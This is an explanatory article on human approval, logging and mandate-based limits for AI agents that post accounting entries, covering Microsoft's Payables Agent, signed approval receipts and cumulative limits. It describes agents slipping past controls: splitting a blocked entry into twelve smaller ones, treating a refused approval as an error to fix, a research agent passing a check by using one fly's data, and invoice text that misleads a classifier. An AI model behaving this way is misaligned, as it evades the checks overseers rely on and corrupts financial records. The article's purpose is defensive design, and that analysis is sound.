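4. If the system is reusing an earlier decision, the new case must match the old one, the earlier reviewer's credentials must still be good enough, and the decision must trace back to a person or to an automatic rule that the policy allows. The system writes a fresh record each time. If an automatic rule makes the decision directly, the checks that the rule specifies must pass.

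If any condition fails, the action doesn't run. A company that wants human-only approval could switch off the automatic rules and keep the rest. It should probably switch off reuse of approvals too, since nobody looks at the new entry when an earlier approval is reused. Letting the approver edit also conflicts with strict separation of duties.

The researchers surveyed agent tools, policy checkers and workflow engines, and found none that met all four conditions as supplied. Claude Code and Cursor, for example, can ask permission before running a command, but they don't leave an approval record that a later check could use. Configuring some of the surveyed systems might close particular gaps.

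To test the design, the researchers replayed 271,035 records from three public collections: 33,056 code changes that agents had proposed on GitHub, 236,532 machine translations that people had edited for Wikipedia, and 1,447 writing suggestions that people had accepted, edited or rejected. The replay produced the same hash every time for the 252,386 records that included the content itself. About 8 percent of the translations had no stored text to check. The matching hashes offer some reassurance about the record-keeping, though hashing an unchanged file twice should give the same result.

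The more interesting results are how much human review the optional shortcuts would have saved and how often the outcome would have differed from people's decisions.

| | Code changes | Translations | Writing suggestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews skipped by reusing past decisions | 0.9% | 16.8% | 72.0% |
| Reviews skipped with automatic rules added | 8.5% | 25.0% | 72.0% |
| Share of skipped reviews where the person had decided differently | about 1% | about 42% | about 38% |

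The code rule let through changes that affected only documentation, and it caused little disagreement. The translation rule let through short passages on low-risk subjects if they passed checks on terminology, length and structure. The researchers estimated that people had decided differently on roughly 63 percent of the passages this rule added. The researchers could trace the extra disagreement to the rule because the approval record showed which rule had made each decision.

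They then searched the 25,004 translation disagreements for patterns and could label only 3,444. In most of those, people had smoothed out a clumsy sentence or moved a phrase, and the rule didn't check for either. Some of these edits may be matters of taste, so a disagreement isn't necessarily an error. Still, an accounting rule that checked only the supplier and the amount could similarly let through a cost recorded in the wrong account.

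The researchers also tested the path-checking component on 999 artificial plans, some with an approval missing, of the wrong kind, or present on only some branches. It classified all of them correctly. They describe this as a unit test (a test of one piece of code by itself), and it doesn't measure how well the design would resist an agent looking for a way around it.

The evidence has larger gaps. The study doesn't compare the design with a working approval system, such as GitHub's own protections, so it shows that the design is feasible but not that it catches more than existing systems do. It assumes credential confinement without testing it. The public records contained no proof of the reviewers' credentials, so the researchers assigned made-up ones to check that the code rejected missing, expired and wrong-role credentials. The design handles only one decision-maker per approval, but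 many companies want two for large payments. None of the three collections contains financial records, where a wrong decision can do more harm than an awkward sentence does.

### Draft standards for approval receipts

An approval record in the accounting system's own database is only as trustworthy as whoever runs that database. An auditor who doubts the vendor or the company may want evidence from another source. Schrock's draft proposes a receipt that an outsider can check, even offline.

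The approver signs with a private key kept on a phone, laptop or security key, preferably after a fingerprint or PIN check. The company running the approval software doesn't have the private key, so it can't forge the signature. It could try to register its own key under the controller's name, so the draft requires either the customer to sign the directory that links keys to approvers or a second party on the customer's side to confirm each new entry.

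Before an action, the check on these signatures returns one of three results. "Satisfied" means the evidence meets the requirements, and "refuse" means something definitely doesn't match. "Indeterminate" covers cases such as a policy server failing to respond, and the system must not treat it as a pass. If an action needs two approvers, both must sign a random value created for that occasion, so nobody can combine signatures from different occasions. Software that follows this part of the draft must also pass a set of hostile tests, including an approval for one action presented with a different action, an expired approval, and an initiator approving its own action.

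Schrock describes a receipt as "evidence, not authorization", so the accounting system still has to decide whether to act on it. A receipt doesn't show that the approver understood the entry. It also can't show by itself that nobody has already used the same approval elsewhere. Checking that requires a shared online record at the system that carries out the action.

Schrock submitted the draft as an individual to the Internet Engineering Task Force, the body that publishes many internet standards. As of August 2026, the draft had no route to publication as a standard. It reached its twelfth numbered version that month, about a week after the eleventh.

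Other proposals address related problems. *Agent Delegation Receipts* (Nelson, 2026) proposes a record of the authority that a user delegates to an agent's operator, tied to a measurement of the model's state. *Agent Action Receipts* (Sahu, 2026) links records of agents' actions in a chain and cites several competing drafts. A company building an approval check now can use these ideas without waiting for one format to become standard.

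### Microsoft's Payables Agent

Microsoft sells an agent with some of these restrictions. Its Payables Agent works inside Business Central, an accounting product for small and medium-sized companies. It monitors a mailbox for PDF invoices from suppliers, extracts the details, identifies the supplier and suggests which accounts to use. According to Microsoft's *FAQ for Payables Agent*, the agent has its own user identity, so the records distinguish its work from a person's, and it creates drafts but never posts an invoice without explicit human approval.

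Microsoft's *Payables Agent overview* explains that the agent uses Business Central much as a person does, opening pages, choosing buttons and entering data, with a model deciding each step. It has no short list of functions from which Microsoft could leave out "approve", so a permission set limits which pages, fields and actions it can reach. The agent also reads error messages and tries to fix whatever caused them. An agent like this might treat a refused approval as another error to fix, which is a good reason to have the server enforce the refusal.

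Microsoft has made, or is making, some of the human review steps optional. In the flow the overview described, employees called agent supervisors review the incoming email, help identify an unknown supplier, and review any new supplier record and the draft invoice. The overview marked some steps that were required in the public preview as ones Microsoft intended to make optional later. By June 2026, Microsoft's *Set up Payables Agent* listed "Review email" as a checkbox, so a company that leaves it empty doesn't require anyone to look at the email before the agent starts drafting.

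The rule for draft invoices is less clear, because the FAQ and the overview seem to conflict. The FAQ describes turning a draft into a purchase invoice as a high-risk action that always needs human approval. In the overview, whether a supervisor reviews the draft depends on the agent's settings and its confidence, and the agent then turns the draft into an invoice itself. A finance team could test this by sending in an invoice from a familiar supplier and checking whether it reaches the list of purchase invoices without anyone approving it. Even if it does, the invoice is still unposted, so another check remains.

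Business Central has stricter controls for new suppliers. It blocks any supplier record the agent creates until a person unblocks it, and the agent has no function for approving suppliers. Microsoft notes that companies usually confirm a new supplier's bank details by calling the supplier's finance department. Creating a fake supplier is a common way to steal from a company, so it makes sense to require a person for this step.

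How firmly the software prevents the agent from posting depends partly on the customer. According to Microsoft, an administrator can't edit the agent's standard permission set but can copy it, change the copy and assign it to the agent along with other sets. Microsoft's documentation doesn't make clear whether an agent with permission to post would ever do so. A cautious company would leave that permission out of every set it assigns to the agent and check again after each update. Microsoft's *What's new and planned for Dynamics 365 Business Central*, which covers April through September 2026, lists no feature that would let the Payables Agent post. It also includes an improved MCP server through which customers can connect other agents, and those need their own limits.

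The agent's identity doesn't determine who counts as the preparer. A supplier's email starts the work, and the agent runs in the background in the context of whichever user activated it. A company that wants to bar that user from approving the resulting invoices would probably have to add the rule to its own approval process. ITWeb's *Keeping the human in the finance loop* recommends reviewing the existing list of who may approve what and deciding how it applies to documents an agent prepared.

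Other vendors restrict their agents in similar ways. ApprovalMax, which makes approval software for finance teams, launched an agent that compares each bill with the supplier's past bills and flags anything unusual. It can't approve, reject or change a bill. The Paypers' *ApprovalMax launches AI layer for bill approvals* reports that customers had asked for AI never to be recorded as an approver.

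Coupa, which sells purchasing and payment software, gives an agent more of the work. In its first five weeks of live use, the agent put together 14 batches containing 2,395 payments worth $20.1 million, according to PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say*. The agent can't release the money itself, but the approval can come from either a person or a separate system, so Coupa's rule doesn't reserve the final decision for a human.

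## The case for logging, reviewing and reversing instead

Microsoft, ApprovalMax and Coupa all keep their agents from taking the last step alone. A company could instead let the agent post entries, log everything it does, and have people find and reverse the bad entries. Supporters accept that entries nobody has approved will reach the ledger. They argue that mistakes there are easy to fix, and that an accountant who spends the day clicking "approve" has no time to find out why the agent makes them.

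### Why ledgers are easy to correct

An account balance is a sum, so an accountant can correct a mistake by adding an entry that cancels it, however much has happened since. Suppose the agent posts a $9,000 software bill to rent on March 3 and someone notices on March 28. One entry moving $9,000 from rent to software corrects both accounts without changing the thousands of entries in between. Most computer records are harder to correct. Restoring yesterday's copy of a database, for example, also erases today's valid changes.

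The correction gets harder if the system has already used the wrong balance in another calculation. If the company split its rent 60/40 between two departments on March 25, it charged $5,400 of the software bill to one and $3,600 to the other, and the accountant has to reverse those charges too. A good log helps because it shows which later entries used the rent account's balance.

### What a later review can catch

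A later reviewer often has better evidence than an approver. A controller who approves an accrual for legal fees in March can compare it only with the lawyers' estimate, but someone who reviews it in late April has the lawyers' bill and probably the bank statement too.

The reviewer can also look at all the entries together. Software can search a month's log for duplicate bills, suppliers whose costs have moved from one account to another, and amounts far outside the usual range. If the agent has recorded the same supplier's software bills as rent 15 times, a reviewer who sees the pattern can correct the agent's instructions once, while an approver working through a queue may reject each entry separately.

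Human approval also can't catch an entry that the agent never drafted. *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI* (Emett, 2026) describes an accounting team whose AI process calculated accruals from past invoices. When a supplier switched from monthly to quarterly billing, the model did not account for the change and produced no accrual for the month, so the controller had no entry to approve. The team found the gap by comparing the month's figures with what it expected, but the search delayed the close and contributed to an adjustment the following month. The team then added alerts for changes in billing patterns and had the controller review the accrual logic at each close.

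According to Cyprus Mail, the market intelligence firm IDC warned that heavy reliance on manual checks can create new risks, partly because reviewers tire or stop paying attention. IDC expects companies to move gradually from a "human in the loop", who checks individual decisions, to a "human on the loop", who designs, monitors and improves the process. Staff would spend their time finding out why errors happen and fixing the systems that should have prevented them.

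In IDC's survey, 24 percent of organizations already had AI agents in production in finance, and finance respondents had introduced agents into 56 percent of their processes. Depending on the task, 70 to 74 percent of finance and accounting respondents either reviewed exceptions only or kept people involved in most decisions. Those figures combine the two practices, and companies that review only exceptions already let most entries through unseen, so the survey doesn't establish how many companies approve every entry. IDC's preference for monitoring is a forecast and a recommendation, and the reported figures don't compare error rates under monitoring and human approval.

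### What auditors and the law accept

US audit rules don't rule out this approach. The PCAOB's AS 2201 treats a control as deficient if it doesn't let staff prevent or detect misstatements "on a timely basis" in the normal course of their work. The deficiency becomes a material weakness, the most serious kind, if there is a reasonable possibility that a material misstatement of the annual or interim financial statements will get past the company's controls. AS 2201 doesn't require a person to approve each journal entry. A review that reliably finds large errors before the company issues those statements could meet the test.

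A company can have a material weakness even when its statements contain no material error, so it can't defend a monthly review just by pointing out that nothing has gone wrong. AS 2201 also directs auditors' attention to period-end entries and adjustments, and to unusual transactions that lead to late entries. A company that let its agent post freely all month might still have to show how it controls entries made in the last few days.

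The Sarbanes–Oxley Act of 2002 requires the management of a US public company to assess its internal control over financial reporting every year and report the result. It also requires the chief executive and chief financial officer to certify the company's quarterly and annual reports. Management has these duties whether a clerk, a script or an agent posts the entries, but the duties don't specify whether approval must come before posting.

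Emett's guidance, released in February 2026 by the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations of the Treadway Commission (COSO), is more specific about AI. The PCAOB names COSO's internal control framework as an example in its sample audit report. In one example from the AI guidance, an agent posts a reconciliation automatically when its confidence in a match exceeds a validated threshold and no policy exception applies. Everything else goes to a person. Several people must approve any change to the threshold, and the company then samples the results to confirm they are still accurate.

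When an agent makes postings unattended, Emett calls for keeping full audit trails, tracking errors and reversals, and occasionally repeating the agent's reconciliations by hand. If the reversal rate falls from 0.5 percent to 0.2 percent, the agent may have improved, or the reviewers may have missed more errors.

Under COSO's guidance, management is relying on the AI if it approves a posting using only the AI's output, and COSO expects evidence such as the prompt, the configuration, the model version and the reasons for any sampling. COSO treats the case differently if a person repeats the matching on all or some of the items. So the agent still needs to be tested if a controller approves a posting after reading only the agent's summary.

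The European Union's AI Act requires both logging and human oversight, but only for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 12 requires these systems to record events automatically throughout their lifetime. Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system effectively, including by overriding its output or stopping it. This general oversight rule doesn't require a person to approve every action. Lawmakers added a stricter rule for certain uses of remote biometric identification, where two people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it.

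These duties don't apply yet. They were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amendment that took effect in July postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* (2026) explains. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), they now apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices and lifts. Annex III includes recruitment, workforce management and creditworthiness, but not ordinary bookkeeping. The rules therefore wouldn't normally cover an agent that only posts accruals, though they could cover one that also assessed individual customers' creditworthiness.

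### The cost of approving 400 entries a day

Suppose an agent posts 400 entries a day and 0.5 percent of them, or two a day, are wrong. If someone reviews the log after 20 working days, there will be 40 wrong entries, which will have been in the records for an average of 10 working days. Approving each entry beforehand, at one minute apiece, would take 6.7 hours a day, which is most of a full-time job.

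How long the errors stand depends heavily on how often someone reviews the log. With *n* entries a day, an error rate *p* and a review every *T* days, each review covers *npT* wrong entries with an average age of *T*/2 days. The product of these two numbers roughly measures exposure in error-days, where one error-day is one wrong entry standing for one working day.

| Time between reviews | Wrong entries at each review | Average age | Error-days in 20 working days |
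|---|---|---|---|
| 20 days | 40 | 10 days | 400 |
| 5 days | 10 | 2.5 days | 100 |
| 1 day | 2 | half a day | 20 |

Reviewing weekly cuts the exposure by three-quarters and doesn't have to take much more work, since the reviewer looks at the same entries in smaller batches.

Suppose an accountant's time costs $60 an hour. Over 20 days, approving 8,000 entries takes 133 hours and costs $8,000. If software instead tests all 8,000 entries later and flags 400 for a person to review at three minutes each, the review takes 20 hours. Correcting the 40 wrong entries at 15 minutes each takes another 10, so the total is $1,800. Reviewing later saves the company $6,200, or $155 for each wrong entry. If both methods find every error, approving in advance is worth the money only if a wrong entry does more than $155 of damage, on average, before someone corrects it.

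A software bill recorded under rent for ten days mid-month probably does no damage. But the assumption that both methods find every error is optimistic about both. The software might miss ten of the 40 errors, and those could stay in the ledger for years.

A company could look for such misses by having a person check a random sample. Sampling is better at measuring the agent's error rate than at finding the errors. A sample of 100 entries from the month's 8,000 has only about a 40 percent chance of including any of the 40 wrong ones. A sample of 600 has about a 96 percent chance but contains only three of them on average.

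The assumption of a steady error rate is another weak point. Emett warns that automation can turn a small error into a systemic one. If a model update raised the agent's error rate to 5 percent on the first day of the month, 400 wrong entries would accumulate before a monthly review, whereas an attentive approver might notice the problem that morning. This is a good reason to inspect a sample right after any change to the agent, even if the full review comes later.

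Companies already spend a lot of time checking what AI produces. IT-Online's *As AI expands, finance leaders demand transparency* (2026) reports a survey of more than 2,000 senior finance decision-makers, in which finance professionals spent nearly 13 hours a week reconstructing, validating and defending AI outputs. Almost one in five spent 30 hours or more. The survey comes from a white paper by Sage, which has an interest in a high figure because it sells accounting software and promotes AI that explains its answers. Much of this work would remain if the agent could post entries by itself. Interviews in IDC's *The Emerging Economics of Agentic AI in the Finance Function* suggest that finance teams are building workflows to review exceptions and check whether results are repeatable, and a company relying on later review would need these workflows too.

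### Payments, publication and filing before the review

The $155 figure holds only if reversing the change fixes the problem. Reversing it often doesn't if the company has since paid a supplier, published its accounts or filed a return.

Suppose 100 of the agent's 400 daily entries are supplier bills, and the company pays them every Friday. At the same error rate, ten wrong bills go through in 20 working days, and the month-end review finds them after the company has paid. If the average overpayment is $2,000 and the company recovers 80 percent of it, it loses $4,000. Chasing ten suppliers for two hours each costs another $1,200. The total is $5,200, compared with the $6,200 the company saved by not approving entries.

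Approving only the supplier bills would take 33 hours and cost $2,000, so here it makes sense to approve the bills and review everything else later. It might be cheaper still to move the review to Thursday and check each week's bills before the payment run. A wrong entry could then stay in the ledger for a few days without costing any money.

Publication is much the same, but the company publishes accounts far less often than it pays bills, so one review of the month's entries shortly before the accounts go out may be enough. If the review comes afterwards, the harm from an error depends on what the bank and other readers have already done with the figures, and may be unrelated to the error's size.

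Once a company has filed a record, correcting it can involve an outside authority. A company that finds a mistake in a filed sales tax return usually has to submit a correction and may owe interest or a penalty. A public company that finds a material error in its filed financial statements may have to restate them.

The case for letting an agent act before anyone reviews its work is therefore much stronger for posting entries than for paying, publishing or filing. A company could let the agent post entries all month and still require a person to approve the finished accounts.

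### How long frauds last

A company that plans to review its records every 20 days may do so badly or not at all. Fraud cases give some idea of how long problems can go undetected. ACFE's *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases that members of the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The typical fraud lasted 12 months before anyone detected it. Financial statement fraud, in which someone deliberately misstates the accounts, typically lasted 24 months.

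Tips uncovered 43 percent of the frauds, more than internal audit (15 percent) and management review (13 percent) combined. Over half the tips came from employees, and many of the rest from customers and suppliers. Active checking tended to be quicker. Frauds first detected by automated transaction monitoring had typically run for seven months, compared with eight for account reconciliation and 18 for external audits.

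Shorter frauds also caused smaller losses. The median loss was $40,000 for frauds that ended within six months and $100,000 for those that lasted seven to twelve months. ACFE's figures can't show that monitoring caused the lower losses, since organizations that monitor their transactions may also differ in other ways.

These are cases of human fraud, so they provide little evidence of how often agents make mistakes or how long those mistakes last. Only 11 percent of the cases involved no concealment, whereas an agent that puts a bill under the wrong account usually isn't hiding anything, which should make the error easier to find. But there may be fewer tips about agents. A supplier who wasn't paid will complain, but one who was paid twice may keep quiet, and an agent has no personal spending that could make colleagues suspicious.

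Even seven months is much longer than 20 working days. A company that relies on later review should measure how old its errors are when someone finds them.

### Reading an agent's log

Agents also create a new problem for reviewers, because an agent can reach the right number by the wrong method. For *The Oversight Fallacy*, a report from the research institute Data & Society, Passi and Singh (2026) studied a computational biology laboratory that tests AI agents on ordinary research tasks. One task was to compare how fast fruit flies moved with a light on and off. The agent was supposed to calculate an average for each fly and then average across the group, but it used one fly's data to represent all of them.

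That fly happened to move at close to the group's average speed, so the agent's answer fell within the permitted margin and passed. The researchers found the shortcut only when they reviewed the agent's steps.

An accounting agent could do the same thing by copying February's legal fees into March. In a quiet month the figure would be close to the lawyers' eventual bill, so it would look fine to a controller approving it and to a reviewer comparing it with the bill. But it would be badly wrong in the first month with a trial. The fruit fly case is a good argument for keeping logs, whether or not a person approves the entries.

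Reading the agents' logs could take longer than approving each entry. Passi and Singh cite a test in which a system of five agents identified the westernmost and easternmost US cities where presidents were born. The agents exchanged 90 messages totaling 7,230 words. If each accounting entry produced only a tenth as much text, 400 entries a day would produce about 289,000 words. At 240 words a minute, reading them would take 20 hours, three times as long as approving the entries at a minute each.

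Nobody would read all of the logs, so a company would have to rely on software and samples. The records may also be scattered among the agent's plans, its memory and the tools it used. Asking the agent to explain itself isn't a good substitute for reviewing them. Passi and Singh point out that a model's account of its own reasoning can be incomplete or wrong. They also think an approval button solves the problem only if the person pressing it can tell what the agent has done. Their evidence comes from biology, and reviewing an accounting agent may be easier because journal entries are more uniform than research tasks.

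People who prefer human-only approval reply that a log is useful only if it is complete, inaccessible to the agent, and read in time. A company can take steps to meet each of these conditions.

The accounting server should write the log in the same database transaction that posts the entry, so that no entry can reach the ledger without a line in the log. Numbering the lines lets a reviewer spot a gap, and comparing the number of entries in the ledger with the number of postings recorded in the log can reveal an entry that someone wrote straight into the database. The log must also include the agent's instructions, the model version and the documents it used, because a reviewer who saw only the accounts and amounts couldn't catch the equivalent of the fruit fly shortcut.

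Keeping the log out of the agent's reach means storing a copy on a system that the agent's credentials don't open. Of the fraud cases in ACFE's data, 14 percent involved altered transactions in the accounting system and 12 percent involved deleted or omitted ones. A hash chain makes similar changes to the log detectable. Each line includes a hash of the line before it, so if someone changes line 500, it no longer matches the hash in line 501. An agent that could rewrite the whole log could recalculate every later hash, but the final one would no longer match a copy that the company had saved elsewhere.

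The company also has to keep the log long enough. The AI Act sets a minimum of six months for logs from high-risk systems, although other laws may require longer. The typical fraud in ACFE's data went on for a year, so a company that kept only the minimum would have lost the logs from the first six months by the time such a fraud ended.

A reviewer needs to read the log before the company pays, publishes or files, and a busy reviewer can miss that deadline. The company might therefore have its software hold Friday's payments until a person signs off on the week's log. That would be human-only approval for payments, and the software would again need to distinguish the reviewer from an agent using the reviewer's login.

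## The case for letting agents approve within set limits

A company's controller can approve a whole class of entries in advance, rather than approving each one or reviewing them all afterwards. This advance approval, called a mandate, covers a defined range of actions, amounts and dates. For example, a mandate might cover accruals of up to $10,000 each for six regular suppliers, dated in March and recorded in four named expense accounts. An ordinary program with fixed rules then compares each of the agent's entries with those terms, posts the ones that fit and holds the rest for a person.

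Accounting systems already post some entries without individual approval. Depreciation, which spreads the cost of equipment over the years of its use, usually posts every month from a schedule that somebody approved once. Supporters of mandates want to treat many of an agent's entries the same way.

The best argument for letting agents approve within set limits is that people's attention does more good when they write an agent's mandate than when they approve each entry. Someone writing a mandate can spend a week on it, consult the auditors and test the terms on last year's entries, while someone approving 400 entries a day has about a minute for each. GOLDAi's *Response to Consultation*, sent in July 2026 to the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, argues that human accountability is effective when people design the rules and handle the cases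 referred to them under those rules. It cites a bank whose agent proposes rules for detecting fraud and whose analysts approve every rule before it takes effect. GOLDAi's founder, Malka Sprung, discloses a commercial interest, including a pending patent on parts of the design.

A mandate is also a preventive control, and the monitor described earlier can enforce it with one change. The monitor checks for an earlier grant(*p*, *m*), in which a person *p* accepted the terms *m*, instead of an earlier approve(*p*, *c*). When an entry posts, the monitor also checks that its content *c* satisfies *m*. Entries outside the mandate never reach the ledger, but a person no longer accepts each entry.

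### Sorting changes by risk

Few people would require human approval for every change. *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, guidance from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, warns that sending every action to a person leads reviewers to approve without proper checks. It recommends matching approval to risk, so that agents can read data freely, low-risk changes need one reviewer, and riskier operations, including financial transactions, need stricter approval.

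AWS allows standing approvals for routine operations, but only if each covers a specific command, resource or pattern of values and somebody can revoke it. Riskier operations should either be ineligible or need reconfirming at set intervals. AWS advises against ever approving all future operations of a given type without limits on their content. A company applying this to its ledger might use tiers like these:

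| Change | Approval |
|---|---|
| Matching a bank receipt to an invoice for the same amount | Fixed rule |
| Accrual of up to $10,000 for a regular supplier | Mandate, renewed each quarter |
| Larger accrual, new supplier or unusual account | Controller |
| Publishing the accounts, or changing a supplier's bank details | Two people |

AWS wants fixed logic to decide which tier a change belongs to, because a supplier's invoice could contain text that causes a language model to classify the change as low-risk. The logic can also factor in how often similar requests have arrived and at what time of day.

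Some companies already divide the work roughly this way. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Take the Grunt Work Out of Pamarco's Close* cites a Microsoft case study of Pamarco, which makes components for printing and packaging. Pamarco has automated about 40 percent of its month-end close tasks across seven legal entities. Its agents check the task list every hour and run any task whose preconditions are met, while employees handle exceptions and approvals.

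### Separating a proposal from permission to act

*Authority–Inference Separation in Agentic Finance* (Gong, Samawi and Medda, 2026) sets out a detailed design for the checker. It starts from the principle that a model's conclusion that a payment should happen gives the model no authority to make it. If the agent proposed recording a $9,000 accrual for cleaning, the design would handle it in four steps.

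1. The agent fills in a typed proposal, a form in which each field accepts only one kind of value. The fields include the action, amount and recipient, the mandate it relies on, and the person accountable for that mandate. The agent can attach its reasons, but the checker gives them no weight.
2. A separate program checks that the agent is on the company's register, the mandate is in force, the policy version is current, the amount is within the limit, and any approvals the policy requires are present. It returns either a signed token or a refusal, with a code for the reason. If it can't verify something important, it refuses or sends the proposal to a person.
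3. The token covers the hash of that exact proposal, expires after a set time and works once, like a bound approval.
4. The program that carries out the action checks the token again and marks it as used in the same operation.

Gong and colleagues tested a prototype on 48 artificial cases, made by applying 12 scenarios to each of four areas: treasury, trade finance, lending and investment operations. Nine of the 12 scenarios were unauthorized requests, two were legitimate, and one was a payment for a service that never arrived. They compared letting the agent act directly, having the software running the agent make the checks, and having the separate checker make them.

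| | Unauthorized requests that got through | Legitimate requests that got through |
|---|---|---|
| Agent acts directly | 36 of 36 | 8 of 8 |
| Checks in the agent's own software | 20 of 36 | 8 of 8 |
| Separate checker | 0 of 36 | 8 of 8 |

The middle figure follows from how the researchers built that arrangement. It blocked excessive amounts, forbidden assets, expired mandates and missing approvals. These four scenarios in each of four areas account for 16 requests. It had no mechanism for outdated policies, instructions hidden in the input, reused permissions, or a change of recipient or payment route after the check. These five scenarios in each area make up the other 20.

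The zero has a similar explanation. A program required to refuse every mismatched token should refuse all those the researchers present. Gong and colleagues say that results of exactly zero or 100 percent are to be expected. The test confirms that the code meets its specification, which is useful to know about a financial control. It doesn't show how often a company using the design would make an unauthorized payment, because the researchers called no live model and simulated no stolen keys, simultaneous requests or attackers who adapt. They also wrote the weaker arrangements and the attacks.

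I would use the 20 failures as a buyer's checklist. A vendor whose product checks the supplier's name inside the agent's own software should be able to explain what happens if the name changes right after the check.

### How a person signs a mandate

The checker also needs evidence that a person granted the mandate. AP2's *Agent Authorization* describes one way to provide it. AP2, the Agent Payments Protocol, is a proposed set of rules for purchases that agents make on people's behalf, but the method is meant to work for other actions too.

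The agent first proposes terms. The user reads them on a "trusted surface", a screen that the verifying party trusts to show the terms accurately and obtain the user's consent. If the user agrees, the system signs the terms and gives the agent the resulting mandate. When the agent later tries to buy something, the seller or another verifier asks for the mandate and checks it.

A closed mandate covers one exact transaction, much as the controller's approval covers one version of the accrual. An open mandate sets conditions for a transaction whose details nobody knows yet, and it identifies the agent's cryptographic key. When the agent finds a suitable purchase, it signs a closed mandate with that key and presents both mandates to the verifier. The verifier confirms that the closed mandate meets every condition in the open one. In AP2's example, the open mandate lets an agent buy one pair of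 gold sneakers from an approved shop within an hour.

A verifier must treat any condition it doesn't recognize as failed. If a controller's mandate limited the agent to suppliers with a signed contract and the accounting system couldn't check for contracts, the system would refuse the entry. Ignoring the condition would give the agent more authority than the controller had granted.

*SoK* (Mao, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of security for agents that trade and make payments, described AP2 as a research proposal with no widely adopted reference implementation as of early 2026.

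### A minimum level of review

An agent with a sound mandate might still get around the tiers if it can choose how much review its own work receives. Pacella, Papadia and Giliberti (2026), in *Governed Agentic Process Automation*, address this with a design they call Governed APA, in which fixed rules calculate a "floor", or minimum level of review, from the facts of the case. The model proposes a level, and the system uses the proposal or the floor, whichever is stricter. If the model's answer is unusable, the system uses fixed rules to choose a level no lower than the floor.

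For a case *e*, let π(*e*) be the level the model proposes and *r*(*e*) the floor. The system applies

*g*(*e*) = max(π(*e*), *r*(*e*)),

where a higher value means more review. Since the larger of two values can't be below either one, *g*(*e*) is never below *r*(*e*). If several rules apply to a case, the strictest sets the floor.

The researchers tried this on 166 records of new employees, 43 of whom needed a person's approval because they combined extensive data access with a management role or contractor status. Without the floor, the model Qwen2.5 sent none of the 43 for approval, even though its written assessments identified elevated risk. With the floor, all 43 went to a person. Llama 3.1 sent all 43 without the floor but also sent cases that didn't need approval, which a floor can't correct because it can only raise the level of review.

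The 43 out of 43 result was inevitable once the rule was in place. The zero is more informative because it shows that a model can recognize a risk and still choose too little review, but both models date from 2024 and current ones may do better. The records also concerned hiring, where a field such as "contractor" is either right or wrong. Pacella and colleagues limit their guarantee to cases with correct inputs, but in accounting the agent often supplies those inputs. If the floor requires a person to approve anything recorded as legal fees, and the agent records a lawyer's bill as office costs, that requirement doesn't apply.

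### Twelve entries of $9,000

The main weakness of a limit on each entry is that the agent can stay under it repeatedly. With a limit of $10,000, twelve entries of $9,000 would put $108,000 into the ledger without human approval.

An agent could split an entry to get under its limit without any intent to deceive. Suppose it submits one entry for $108,000 and the server rejects it for exceeding a $10,000 limit. An agent that treats errors as problems to fix, as Microsoft's Payables Agent does, might divide the entry into twelve of $9,000 each. Gong and colleagues did not include splitting among the nine types of unauthorized request they tested, but their checker consults the current state of the accounts and could include a running total.

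The remedy is a cumulative limit. Let *S* be the total already posted under the mandate this month, *a* the new amount and *L* the monthly limit. The checker posts the entry only if *S* + *a* ≤ *L*. With *L* at $30,000, three entries of $9,000 bring the total to $27,000. A fourth would bring the total to $36,000, so that entry goes to a person.

*Mandato* (Racioppi, 2026) describes a design for a program that sits between an agent and its MCP servers and applies limits of this kind. A signed mandate lists the functions the agent may call and puts each in one of three classes: run automatically, ask a person to confirm, or forbid. Each function can also have a cumulative quota, such as a total payment amount for the life of the mandate. The design is still under construction, and Racioppi reports no test results.

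The effectiveness of a cumulative limit depends on which amounts it adds together. Every row in the table below also includes the $10,000 limit on each entry.

| Additional limit | Pattern of the $9,000 entries | Amount posted without a person |
|---|---|---|
| None | All to one supplier | $108,000 |
| $30,000 a month for each supplier | All to one supplier in one month | $27,000 |
| $30,000 a month for each supplier | Three to each of four suppliers | $108,000 |
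| $50,000 a month for all suppliers | Spread over four suppliers in one month | $45,000 |
| $50,000 a month for all suppliers | Half on March 31, half on April 1 | $90,000 |

A rolling 30-day total would fix the problem in the last row. The company also has to decide how to count corrections. If a $9,000 reversal reduces the total by $9,000, an agent could record an expense in March, reverse it in April, and still have its full allowance after moving profit from one month to the next. The company can avoid this by adding up the size of every entry, whether it increases or decreases an account.

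Several agents can together exceed a limit that each of them respects. Racioppi's design lets an agent pass part of its authority to another agent, as long as the second mandate is no broader than the first. But an agent with a $30,000 quota could issue three mandates with the same quota, which together would allow $90,000. Racioppi lists the interaction between quotas and delegation as an unresolved question. One answer is to keep a single counter for the original mandate and count every agent's entries against it.

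The agent must also be unable to change the counter. In AP2's description, the agent itself narrows an open mandate after it receives a receipt. An agent that failed to do this could present the same mandate again. An accounting system should therefore keep its own total and update it in the same database transaction as the posting, as with single-use approvals.

Even a perfect counter cannot distinguish a split entry from honest work. If a company receives twelve genuine bills for $9,000 in a month, a $30,000 monthly limit holds nine of them for a person to review. Raising the limit would hold fewer genuine bills, but it could also let more mistakes through. Racioppi writes that "constraints bound authority, not judgment", and a limit on the total cannot catch an entry for the right amount in the wrong account.

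### How accurately agents keep books

How much that matters depends on how good the agent's judgment is. *APEX-Accounting* (Benchek, Bennett and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models on 160 month-end tasks in ten invented companies, each with its own accounting records, spreadsheets and PDFs. Accountants wrote the tasks and the grading criteria. In the July results, the best model, Claude Fable 5, met 56.4 percent of the criteria overall and 51 percent on schedules and accruals, the hardest kind of task.

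The models were also inconsistent. Each tried every task eight times, and no model got more than 2.6 percent of the tasks completely right on all eight attempts. The most that any model got right at least once was 21.5 percent. Benchek and colleagues attributed most of the failures they examined to errors in reasoning, and fewer to errors in finding information or following instructions. They also mention an earlier test, Penrose's AccountingBench (2025), in which agents closed the books of one real software company, but newer models have overtaken the ones it covered.

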